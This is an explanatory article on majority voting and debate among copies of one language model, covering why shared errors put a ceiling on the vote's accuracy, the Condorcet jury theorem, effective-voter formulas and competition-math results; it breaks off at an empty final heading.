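# Majority voting and debate among copies of one language model, and the limit set by their shared errors

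## What it means to run many copies of one model, and why their errors matter

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing how probable each possible continuation of a text is and picking one. The choice involves chance, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers have tried to use this variation in two ways. In majority voting, they run the model several times on one question and return the most common answer, even if it has fewer than half the votes. In multi-agent debate, the runs answer separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, revise over several rounds, and then vote. Each run is a copy of the model with the same weights, the numbers set by training, so the copies differ only through chance or their prompts.

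Both methods often raise accuracy at first, sometimes by a lot, and then stop helping, mainly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the copies make. The advantage of many copies over one therefore depends on how often most of them make the same mistake, and on whether debate can correct it.

### How a model samples an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

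A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less probable tokens. If a token has score z, its probability at temperature T is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, their probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature falls towards 0, the probability of the top token approaches 100%. At 0, the software picks that token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

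One early token can change everything after it. For example, a solution to a word problem that starts by defining an unknown x will take different steps from one that starts with a subtraction, and the two may reach different answers.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should make all copies produce identical text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still return varying text at this setting. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with traffic, which causes tiny rounding differences. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* describes the company's test of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all the same for the first 102 tokens. Voting needs more variety than that, so researchers set the temperature above zero.

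Many different chains of reasoning can end in the same final answer, so the probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question is the combined probability of all the texts that lead to it. The answer with the highest probability is the model's most common answer. With enough copies, the vote settles on that answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Voting and debate on one question

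In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a math problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595.

To put this to a majority vote, a researcher would:

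1. send the question to the model, say, five times, with no copy seeing another's reply;
2. reduce each reply to its final number;
3. return the number that occurs most often.

Suppose the five numbers are 595, 225, 595, 560 and 315. The vote returns the correct answer, 595, with only two votes out of five, because the three wrong copies each gave a different number. If three copies instead misread the clause about emeralds in the same way and all arrive at 560, the vote returns 560. This is a shared error, and adding more copies with the same tendency would only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

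Du and colleagues print a debate between two copies. In round one, each answers alone. The first copy calls the number of rubies x, never works out that x is 140, and reaches 225 by guessing, while the second gets 595. A program then pastes each copy's full reply into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response. In round two, the second copy stays at 595. The first now uses the correct 140 rubies but repeats an earlier mistake about the emeralds, counts 245 of them, and gets 560. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies for two rounds, but a vote between these two copies after round two would be a tie. A third round brings both copies to 595.

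The first copy revised its answer in two different ways. In round two it reworked part of the problem. In the last exchange it wrote that it agreed with the second copy and gave the total, with no new arithmetic. The final 595 counts as correct in an accuracy score either way, but a copy that adopts its neighbour's total without checking could just as easily adopt a wrong one. Conformity means switching to the answer most peers gave, whether or not it is right, and it looks exactly like correction when the peers are right. Du and colleagues found that debate scored higher than voting in their first experiments, but a higher score alone cannot show whether the copies corrected their errors or conformed.

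"Debate" also has an older meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest in which two agents argue against each other and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The contest is meant to help a weaker judge supervise stronger systems. In multi-agent debate, the copies have no judge and no assigned sides, and any of them may change its answer. Results from one procedure are therefore weak evidence about the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that listening to advocates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but this is no evidence that copies correct one another.

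### The experiments that raised the hope

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) made majority voting among copies a standard technique. The paper's term, self-consistency, is now the usual name for voting when the copies write out their reasoning before answering. Wang, Wei and colleagues showed four models, with between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters, a few worked solutions so that they would reason step by step. They sampled 40 answers per question, averaged the results over 10 runs, and compared the vote with the model's single greedy answer.

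On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the better of two GPT-3 versions from 60.1% to 78.0%, without further training. One example shows where such gains come from. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy solution, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, gave 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different methods. Greedy decoding may not produce the answer that the model gives most often across samples.

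Wang and colleagues' explanation was that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. Their tables also show that voting helps little when few or none of a model's answers are correct. Voting raised the smallest model, UL2-20B, only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2-20B scored 0.0% with either one answer or forty, and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA stayed at 8.2%.

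Most of the gain also came from the first few samples. On a set of algebra questions, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sampled answer, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty. Its greedy answer scored 23.6%, so the first few votes made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling. Wang and colleagues advised starting with 5 or 10 samples, since performance in most cases "saturates quickly".

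Two years later, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a larger claim in *More Agents Is All You Need*. They applied plain sampling and voting to arithmetic, general knowledge, chess and programming, using up to 40 copies and running each experiment 10 times. Two programs rarely match word for word, so for programming they chose the answer most similar to the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. They ran GPT-4 only once per question, for comparison.

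| Model | GSM8K, one copy | GSM8K, 40 copies | MATH, one copy | MATH, 40 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35 | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama2-70B | 54 | 74 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73 | 85 | 29 | 39 |
| GPT-4 | 88 | – | 40 | – |

Forty copies of the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 beat one copy of the 70-billion-parameter version, 59% to 54%. Forty copies of GPT-3.5 came within three points of GPT-4 on GSM8K and within one point on MATH. Results like these can suggest that running enough copies of a weak model turns it into a strong one.

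This comparison is uneven, though, because the small Llama2 gets forty answers and the large one gets a single answer. When the large model also gets forty, it reaches 74%, which restores most of its lead. If the compute needed for an answer grows roughly in line with a model's size, forty answers from the small model also take about seven times as much compute as one from the large model.

Li and colleagues also reported that voting helps more as tasks get harder relative to the model. That is true of relative gains, but the absolute gain can be smaller on a harder task. Llama2-13B's accuracy rose by 200% on MATH, which was six percentage points (from 3% to 9%), and by 69% on GSM8K, which was twenty-four points. In a more informative controlled experiment, they asked GPT-3.5 which of several intervals contained a sum of products, and made the task harder by drawing the numbers from wider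 ranges, from 10 up to 400. The gain from voting grew until the range reached 100 to 200, and shrank again at 400. They took this to mean that the hardest version exceeded the model's reasoning ability. As in the last-letter puzzle, voting helps most on questions that a copy gets right some of the time.

*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) reused Li and colleagues' procedure and stopped at 25 copies, because a preliminary test had shown that the results leveled off well before that.

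### Condorcet's theorem and its assumption

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

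Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and five do so 94.2% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is less likely to reach a correct majority.

Copies of a model can fail the independence condition even if they never see each other's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication. Voters who never meet can still read the same misleading evidence or approach a problem in the same way, and such common causes make their errors coincide. Copies of a model have more in common than jurors, who have different life experiences, because the copies share the same weights, the same training data, and usually the same prompt.

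When copies of a model are sampled separately on one fixed question, their answers are independent, and each has the same chance of being right. That chance varies from question to question. The model may favour the right answer on most questions, but on some it favours a particular wrong answer, and there adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong. The Encyclopedia describes the same problem for human juries. Once the analysis holds the common causes of the votes fixed, it is plausible that the votes are independent, but no longer plausible that voters are right more often than not in every case. As copies are added, the accuracy of their vote therefore approaches a ceiling, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, which can be well below 100%.

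### Why this matters for safety

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. These tests often run one copy at a time and record how often it succeeds. If many copies together can do what one copy cannot, a model may pass the test and still be dangerous when used by someone who can afford to run a thousand copies. The single-copy test is a better guide to this danger if shared errors keep the group's performance close to that of one copy.

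Groups of small models have already beaten larger ones on some scientific tasks. *Aviary* (2024) tested agents, which are models that can use tools over many steps, on multiple-choice questions about biological sequences and the research literature. Voting raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both sets. On the sequence questions, an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat one built on the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the small agent had been trained for these tasks and led at every number of samples, so voting alone did not put it ahead. On the literature questions, it did not match the Claude agent when both used voting.

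The effect of running many copies also depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a copy finds a working way into a network once in a hundred attempts, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one success, and an attacker can find it by trying each one. A vote would probably discard the successful attempt, since hardly any other copy would agree with it. Researchers use the term "oracle gap" for how often a right answer appears somewhere in the group minus how often the group's final answer is right. For tasks with a reliable check, many copies can be far more dangerous than voting experiments would lead us to expect.

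The most striking recent case had such a check. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents, set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, found a proof in about 88 hours. The problem was a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the proof shows that they can. Two mathematicians had been working on a closely related approach, and the credit is in dispute. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful insights from each group to the others. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages.

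The proof was checked by computer rather than by a vote among the agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. One valid proof was enough, however many agents had failed to find one. OpenAI describes the model behind the agents as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it reported no run in which a single agent had the same total budget, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model itself.

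## Why adding copies stops helping

When nobody can check the answers, the copies must choose one by voting. The vote's accuracy stops rising at a level that depends only on the model, its prompt and settings, and the questions. A small hypothetical test shows where that level lies.

### The voting limit in one example

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and let p_q be the probability that one copy gets question q right. Suppose p_q is 0.9 on 70 easy questions and 0.2 on the other 30. On the hard questions, the model does worse than random guessing, since each copy has an 80% chance of picking the wrong answer. One copy scores 69% on average, because 70 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 = 69.

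Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately, since fresh samples on one question are independent. Adding copies therefore makes the vote more accurate on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones. The last column of the table gives the score the theorem predicts for independent voters who are each right 69% of the time on every question.

| Copies | Easy questions (%) | Hard questions (%) | Whole test (%) | Prediction from the 69% average (%) |
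|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 20.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 10.4 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 5.8 | 71.1 | 82.3 |
| 9 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 70.5 | 88.8 |
| no end of copies | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 |

With enough copies, the vote is right on all 70 easy questions and wrong on all 30 hard ones. The voting limit is therefore 70%, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The limit is the same whether a copy is right 51% or 99% of the time on an easy question, because with enough copies the majority is right in either case.

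The prediction in the last column is wrong because it applies the model's average accuracy to every question. It is already 11 points too high at five copies, and the error grows as more copies are added.

The limit can also be lower than a single copy's score. If a model always gets 50 out of 100 questions right and has a 40% chance of getting each of the others right, one copy scores 70% on average, but a very large vote scores 50%. The single copy gets about 20 of the harder questions right by chance, while the vote gets them wrong because most copies do.

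### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Scores in the table rise to a peak at three copies, then fall. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern and traces it to the mixture of easy and hard questions.

Two extra votes can change the result only if the vote so far stands at a one-vote margin. From their algebra it follows that going from 2m − 1 copies to 2m + 1 changes the chance of a correct majority on a question by

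(2p − 1) × C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m

where p is the chance that one copy is right and C(2m − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m copies out of 2m − 1. The change is a gain if p is above one half and a loss if p is below it. Its size depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.16 on the hard ones. Because m is an exponent, the gains on easy questions die out faster than the losses on hard ones.

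Going from one copy to three gains about 5.0 easy questions and loses 2.9 hard ones. Going from three to five gains 1.36 and loses 1.38, so the score falls slightly, and going from five to seven gains 0.4 and loses 0.7. In this example the copies agree more when they are right than when they are wrong, so close votes disappear from the easy questions first. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the best number of calls to the model, which comes to about 3.9 here.

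They found the same pattern in real data when they gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. One dataset, AVeriTeC, has 500 claims to check, each with four possible verdicts. Accuracy on it first rose and then fell as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, a copy gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote almost always returns that wrong verdict.

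Accuracy can also fall and then rise as copies are added. Chen and colleagues simulated a test on which each copy has a 0.85 probability of answering correctly on 40% of the questions and a 0.1 probability on the rest. One copy scores 40%, three copies score just over 39%, and larger groups climb back towards 40%. The copies agree more on the questions they usually get wrong, so the losses on those questions at first outweigh the gains on the others.

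These changes can be small. In the 70/30 example, the difference between the best group size and an infinitely large group is a little over one point. In practice, the main problem with large votes is less the harm they do than the amount of compute they use for almost no gain.

### When there are more than two possible answers

Most questions put to language models have many possible wrong answers. For such questions, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that the accuracy of the vote converges to the voting limit as the number of samples grows. The gap shrinks exponentially and is at most of the order of c^−n after n samples, for some constant c greater than 1.

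In the 70/30 example, c is 1.25, so each extra copy eventually removes about a fifth of the remaining gap. Here the vote overshoots its limit at three copies, then approaches it from above.

The exponential decline can be slow, because c can be very close to 1. If the two most common answers to a question have probabilities a and b, each added copy eventually multiplies the less common answer's chance of winning the vote by about 1 − (√a − √b)². For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this factor is 0.6, so a handful of copies is enough to settle the vote. For the hard AVeriTeC claim, where the wrong answer has 56% and the right answer has 34%, the factor is about 0.97, so the right answer's chance of winning halves roughly every 25 copies. If a two-option question splits 51% to 49%, the more common answer needs about 6,800 copies to win 95% of the time.

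*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) suggests sampling until the number of copies is on the order of the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This is a fair guide when one answer is well ahead, but on the 51–49 question it gives 2, which is thousands of copies too few. How quickly the vote settles depends on the gap between the top two answers, which the effective number of answers can miss.

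When the wrong votes are split among several answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If five copies vote and ties are broken at random, the right answer wins 59.6% of the time, although it gets three or more votes only 31.7% of the time. With 25 copies it wins more than 93% of the time, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as more copies are added. If the wrong votes all went to a single answer instead, the right answer's chance of winning would approach zero.

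Voting can help even when a copy is right less than half the time, as long as it gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Bay and Yearick checked how much this matters using recorded answers from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The right answer was the most common answer on 45% of the problems, but it had more than half the votes on only 20%.

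### How the same copies can be both independent and correlated

Answers sampled from copies of one model can be independent on a single question and still have correlated errors over a whole test. Two descriptions that seem to conflict can therefore both be true of the same set of answers. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, describe repeated sampling from one model as "generating multiple independent candidate responses". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, write that "LLM agents are not independent voters", since they share training data and biases.

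On a single question, two copies are both right with probability p_q × p_q, and seeing one answer doesn't help anyone predict the other.

Now pick a question at random and run two copies on it. The chance that both are right is the average of p_q² over all the questions. If the copies were independent over the whole test, that chance would be p̄², where p̄ is the average of p_q. The first number minus the second is the variance of p_q, that is, how widely the chance of success varies from question to question. Dividing by p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, gives the error correlation:

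ρ = Var(p_q) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

ρ is 0 if every question is equally hard for the model, and 1 if copies always get a question right together or wrong together. In the 70/30 example, the variance is 0.1029 and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.2139, so ρ is 0.1029/0.2139, or about 0.48.

In that example, two copies are both wrong on 19.9% of the questions, while two independent voters with the same average accuracy would both be wrong on 9.6%. The copies don't communicate, but if the first gets a question wrong, the chance that the question is one of the 30 hard ones rises from 30% to 77%, so the second will probably get it wrong too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same for different models, whose answers stop being independent over a dataset of mixed difficulty even if they are independent on each question.

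Bay and Yearick measured both kinds of correlation in the recorded Llama answers, which came from five separate sessions. If something other than the question made copies succeed or fail together within a session, the model's success rate on a given problem would vary between sessions by more than expected from chance. It varied barely more than that, and the correlation was 0.0007 on a single problem, compared with 0.40 over the whole set of problems.

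In a larger study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found the same contrast in numerical estimates. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and measured each error in powers of ten. Within one question and one run, the errors of two copies had a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Across all the questions, the typical correlation was 0.906.

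Their data also show how a researcher can find a correlation between copies' errors on a single question even when fresh sampling creates none. Some of their runs used an older version of the prompt and others used a revised one. When they compared answers with the question's average over all runs, the errors of copies in the same team had a correlation of up to 0.65, because those copies shared a prompt. The correlation vanished when they compared each answer with the average for its own run. Errors on a single question are independent only while the prompt stays fixed and the copies don't read each other's answers. Some of the agents that Yang and colleagues study do exchange answers, so their warning also covers this second source of correlation.

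Differences in question difficulty also affect comparisons between language models from different developers. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) added question difficulty to a statistical model of these comparisons, much of the apparent correlation between language models disappeared, and in some cases it changed sign. Shared errors still do harm, because a vote fails on the same questions whether the cause is called "correlation" or "difficulty".

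### The effective number of voters

A popular way to express the effect of correlation is to convert a group of N copies into a smaller number of independent voters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the vote share, the fraction of copies that answer a randomly chosen question correctly. For N independent voters, this variance is p̄(1 − p̄)/N. If every pair of voters has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times as large. The effective number is how many independent voters would give the same variance.

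As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. In the 70/30 example, five copies count as 1.7 independent voters, and adding more can never raise that above 2.1. Statisticians have used the same correction since the 1960s for surveys that interview several people from one household, because members of a household tend to resemble each other.

When repeated answers are used to estimate a model's average score, the effective number of independent answers per problem has a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. Bay and Yearick analysed another set of records, in which two Llama 3 models had attempted each mathematics problem 10,000 times. They found that ρ ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, so the ceiling was around two. Ten thousand answers per problem therefore estimate the average score about as precisely as one answer to each of twice as many problems, and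 improving the estimate further requires more problems.

Treating repeated ratings from one model as independent makes results look far more certain than they are. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model, on a benchmark called VerifyBench. Ignoring the correlation between the ten ratings would typically make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.8. Even for the least correlated model, increasing the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

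The effective number does not determine how accurate a vote will be. A thousand copies with an effective number of two need not vote about as well as two independent people, as two more made-up tests with two-option questions show. On test A, a copy is right with probability 0.95 on half the questions and 0.55 on the other half. On test B, it is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of the questions and 0.35 on the rest. A single copy scores 75% on both tests. The correlation is also 0.21 on both, so the two tests have the same effective number at every group size, with a ceiling of 4.7.

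| Copies | Test A (%) | Test B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 80 | 83 |
| 101 | 92 | 80 |
| no end of copies | 100 | 80 |

With five copies, test B has the higher score. With 101 copies, test A is well ahead and still improving, while test B has fallen back to its limit. Neither ρ nor the effective number predicts this reversal, because both depend on how widely p_q varies, while the voting limit depends on how often the wrong answer is the more common one.

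### When correlation sets a floor under the error

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proved the general version for two-option votes. The voters may have anything in common, such as training data, a prompt or the question itself. Once those shared circumstances are fixed, each voter is right with some probability, independently of the others. As the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared circumstances push that probability below one half. (The theorem sets aside exact ties at one half.)

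On test A, a wrong answer is never the most likely one, so the error falls to zero as copies are added. Correlation only slows the fall, though considerably. Five copies score 80%, while five independent voters with 75% accuracy would score 90%. On test B, a wrong answer is the most likely one on a fifth of the questions, so the error settles at 20% as the group grows, which is higher than the 17% error with five copies.

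Some papers make a stronger claim. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives an error floor for any positive correlation, however small. It studies groups of different models and assumes that a shared factor with a bell-shaped distribution affects every model's errors. The floor follows from this assumption because a bell curve's tails never end, so on some fraction of questions the factor is bad enough to make most of the group wrong. The answers on a real test show whether it has such questions, and the Llama model's 45% on competition problems shows that some tests have many.

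Averaging numerical estimates does not remove systematic error, even when the error is small. In a vote, copies that are only slightly more likely to choose the right option than any other will still choose it as a group if there are enough of them. But if a model's estimates of some quantity are on average three times too high, the average of a thousand estimates will also be about three times too high. This is why Fortuna and Bertalanič found so little benefit from large teams. Averaging the estimates of thirty copies typically reduced the error of a single copy by only 1.7%. Without the systematic error on each question, averaging thirty independent estimates would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

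### What could raise the limit

The limit depends on which answer ranks first on each question, so it rises only if right answers move into first place on more questions. Wu and colleagues consider using a second model to score each solution and giving high-scoring solutions more weight in the vote. Their theorem extends to this case, where the limit is the share of questions on which the right answer has the largest total probability after weighting. They argue informally that the limit rises as long as the scores favour correct solutions on average, but the scores also have to be good on the questions where the ordinary vote fails. Any improvement comes from the scoring model's information, not from the extra copies.

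Raising the temperature is simpler, but there is no general reason for it to help. If a model answered in a single token, temperature could not affect the limit, because it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. When the model writes out its reasoning first, each answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the many texts that lead to it, and raising the temperature can change the ranking of these sums for better or worse. In the Fermi experiments, raising the temperature from 0.4 to as much as 1.0 changed a team's error by at most about 1%.

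Giving each copy a different prompt has a similar weakness. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini on short programming tasks. Varying the instructions raised the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts from 82% to 90%, which is useful when a test suite can pick out the working program. They found no such gain for majority voting, either in their analysis or in their experiments. More variety makes it more likely that at least one copy finds the right answer, but the vote is correct only if that answer is the most common. Bay and Yearick predict that settings which spread the answers out more will raise the voting limit. They have published a plan for testing this but left the experiment to later work.

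## Voting on competition mathematics

Competition mathematics is useful for studying voting because each problem has one short answer that a program can check against the official one. Researchers can therefore estimate a model's voting limit directly by sampling enough answers to each problem.

### Limits measured on eleven models

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, did this for eleven models with public weights, none larger than 32 billion parameters. They used the 2024 and 2025 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an exam for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. They also used MATH500, 500 problems from the MATH collection, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question at least 80 times in the sets it was tested on. The table gives the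 percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | AIME 2025, one copy | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA, one copy | GPQA, limit | MATH500, one copy | MATH500, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.0 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 69.2 | 94.5 | 96.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
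| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 |

Every model's limit was above its single-copy score on every set, unlike in the invented tests on which a large vote does worse than one copy. On AIME 2025, the gains ranged from 4 points for Qwen3-30B to 23 points for Datarus-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model that rose from 37% to 60%.

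A model's single-copy score is a poor guide to its limit under voting. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1 both score about 74.5% with one copy, but their limits are ten points apart. GPT-OSS-20B starts eleven points behind Qwen3-30B, but their limits are level. In Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama2, the larger model regained most of its lead once it voted too. Here voting eliminated the lead, at least on this exam. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and Qwen3-30B keeps a small lead on GPQA and AIME 2024.

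Gains from voting are smaller on GPQA than on AIME for all six models. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question has only three wrong answers, so mistaken copies often choose the same one.

### Thirty problems, 85 answers each

Komiyama and colleagues report how often GPT-OSS-20B answered each AIME 2025 problem correctly. One copy solves 22.3 of the 30 problems on average, and the vote solves 27. On those 27 problems, a single copy would lose an average of 4.9 through occasional mistakes, which voting corrects. The vote fails on the other three, where the copies were right only 14, 3 and 0 times out of 85. A single copy would solve an average of just 0.2 of those three by luck, so voting loses almost nothing there.

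Two of the 27 wins came without a majority. On Problem 28, 36 of the 85 answers were right. On Problem 13 only 17 (20%) were, but no wrong answer came up more often. Problem 30 had nearly as many right answers, 14 (16%), but the vote failed because more copies answered 188 than the correct 240. With so few right answers, the result depends on how the wrong votes split. The win on Problem 13 is fragile, and if a wrong answer came first among another 85 copies, the estimated limit would drop from 90.0% to 86.7%.

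These counts give an error correlation of about 0.46 over the whole exam. By the formula for the effective number of voters, any number of copies is then equivalent to at most 2.2 independent voters. Yet voting cuts the error rate from 25.6% to 10%, far more than two independent voters could achieve, so here too the effective number predicts the vote's accuracy poorly.

The 90% limit also applies only to the settings Komiyama and colleagues used, which were medium reasoning effort and no tools. OpenAI, which made the model, reports 98.7% on the same exam with tools. Changing how each copy worked therefore improved accuracy more than adding any number of copies could have.

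### Right answers that lose the vote

To see how much better than voting a selection method could do, Komiyama and colleagues drew five answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 and tried several ways of picking one, averaging the results over 16 trials.

| Way of choosing among five answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always pick a right answer if there is one | 91.0 |
| Majority voting | 85.4 |
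| The same model reads all five and chooses | 82.9 |
| Reward models (three tested) | 79.8–80.0 |
| Pick at random | 76.3 |

All three reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, did worse than a plain count of votes. So did GPT-OSS-20B when it judged its own answers from the last 5,000 characters of each solution. With answers from Qwen3-30B, however, two reward models scored 89.4% against 88.8% for voting, a difference well within the margin of error.

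The first row needs the answer key, so nobody can use it in practice. The 5.6-point difference between it and voting is the oracle gap for five copies. A perfect selector with five answers would score 91.0%, slightly above the 90.0% for a vote among unlimited copies.

On GPQA, the same comparison gives 86.0% for the perfect selector and 70.1% for voting. This 16-point gap is weak evidence of hidden knowledge because, on multiple-choice questions, a group of answers can easily include the right one by chance. Five random guesses among four options do so 76% of the time.

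Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google had seen a much larger gap four years earlier. Their paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), introduced Minerva, a version of PaLM further trained on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. A vote among 256 copies raised the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's accuracy on MATH from 27.6% to 43.4%. Voting had reached 97% of its final accuracy by 64 copies on MATH and by 16 on the easier GSM8K. The share of MATH problems that at least one copy got right kept rising, reaching 84.5% at 256 copies.

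Lewkowycz and colleagues explained that adding copies has little effect on the vote once the most common answer is settled, but each one is another chance to produce a rare correct answer.

The researchers read solutions to problems that the vote got wrong and a single copy got right, and judged that about 30% of them reached the right answer through incomplete or wrong reasoning. Excluding such cases, they estimated that more than 68% of the problems were solved at least once, about 25 points more than the vote solved. Many of the correct answers that lost the vote were close behind the winner, and the correct answer was among the five most common on 64.9% of the problems.

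Minerva's results also bear on whether many copies of a small model can replace a large one. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 25.4% with 256 votes, less than the 62-billion version scored with one greedy answer. But the 62-billion version scored 43.4% with voting, ten points more than the 540-billion version scored with one greedy answer. The 540-billion version scored 50.3% with 64 votes.

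### When to stop sampling

Since the vote settles quickly on easy problems and slowly on close ones, using the same number of copies for every problem wastes compute. Komiyama and colleagues instead sample one answer at a time and stop when the leader looks safe. After each answer they calculate a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the answers so far favour the hypothesis that the leading answer really is the model's most common one:

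Bayes factor ≈ s × P / (1 − P)

Here s is the number of different answers seen so far, and P is the probability that the leader is truly the most common answer, with a small allowance for answers that haven't turned up yet. Sampling stops when the factor passes a threshold or when 100 answers have been drawn. With the paper's settings, three matching answers in a row give a factor of about 90. A two-to-one split gives only about 4, so sampling continues.

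On MATH500, using an average of three copies per problem under this stopping rule did as well as always using ten, and an average of about ten did as well as always using a hundred. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of copies, because the problems on which it stops early tend to have short solutions.

The rule lets voting use less compute but does not raise its eventual accuracy. Their proof shows that with a high enough threshold and no cap on copies, the rule returns the model's most common answer, right or wrong. It can still take a long time on close problems, because the number of copies it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers.

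### Less to gain on easy tests

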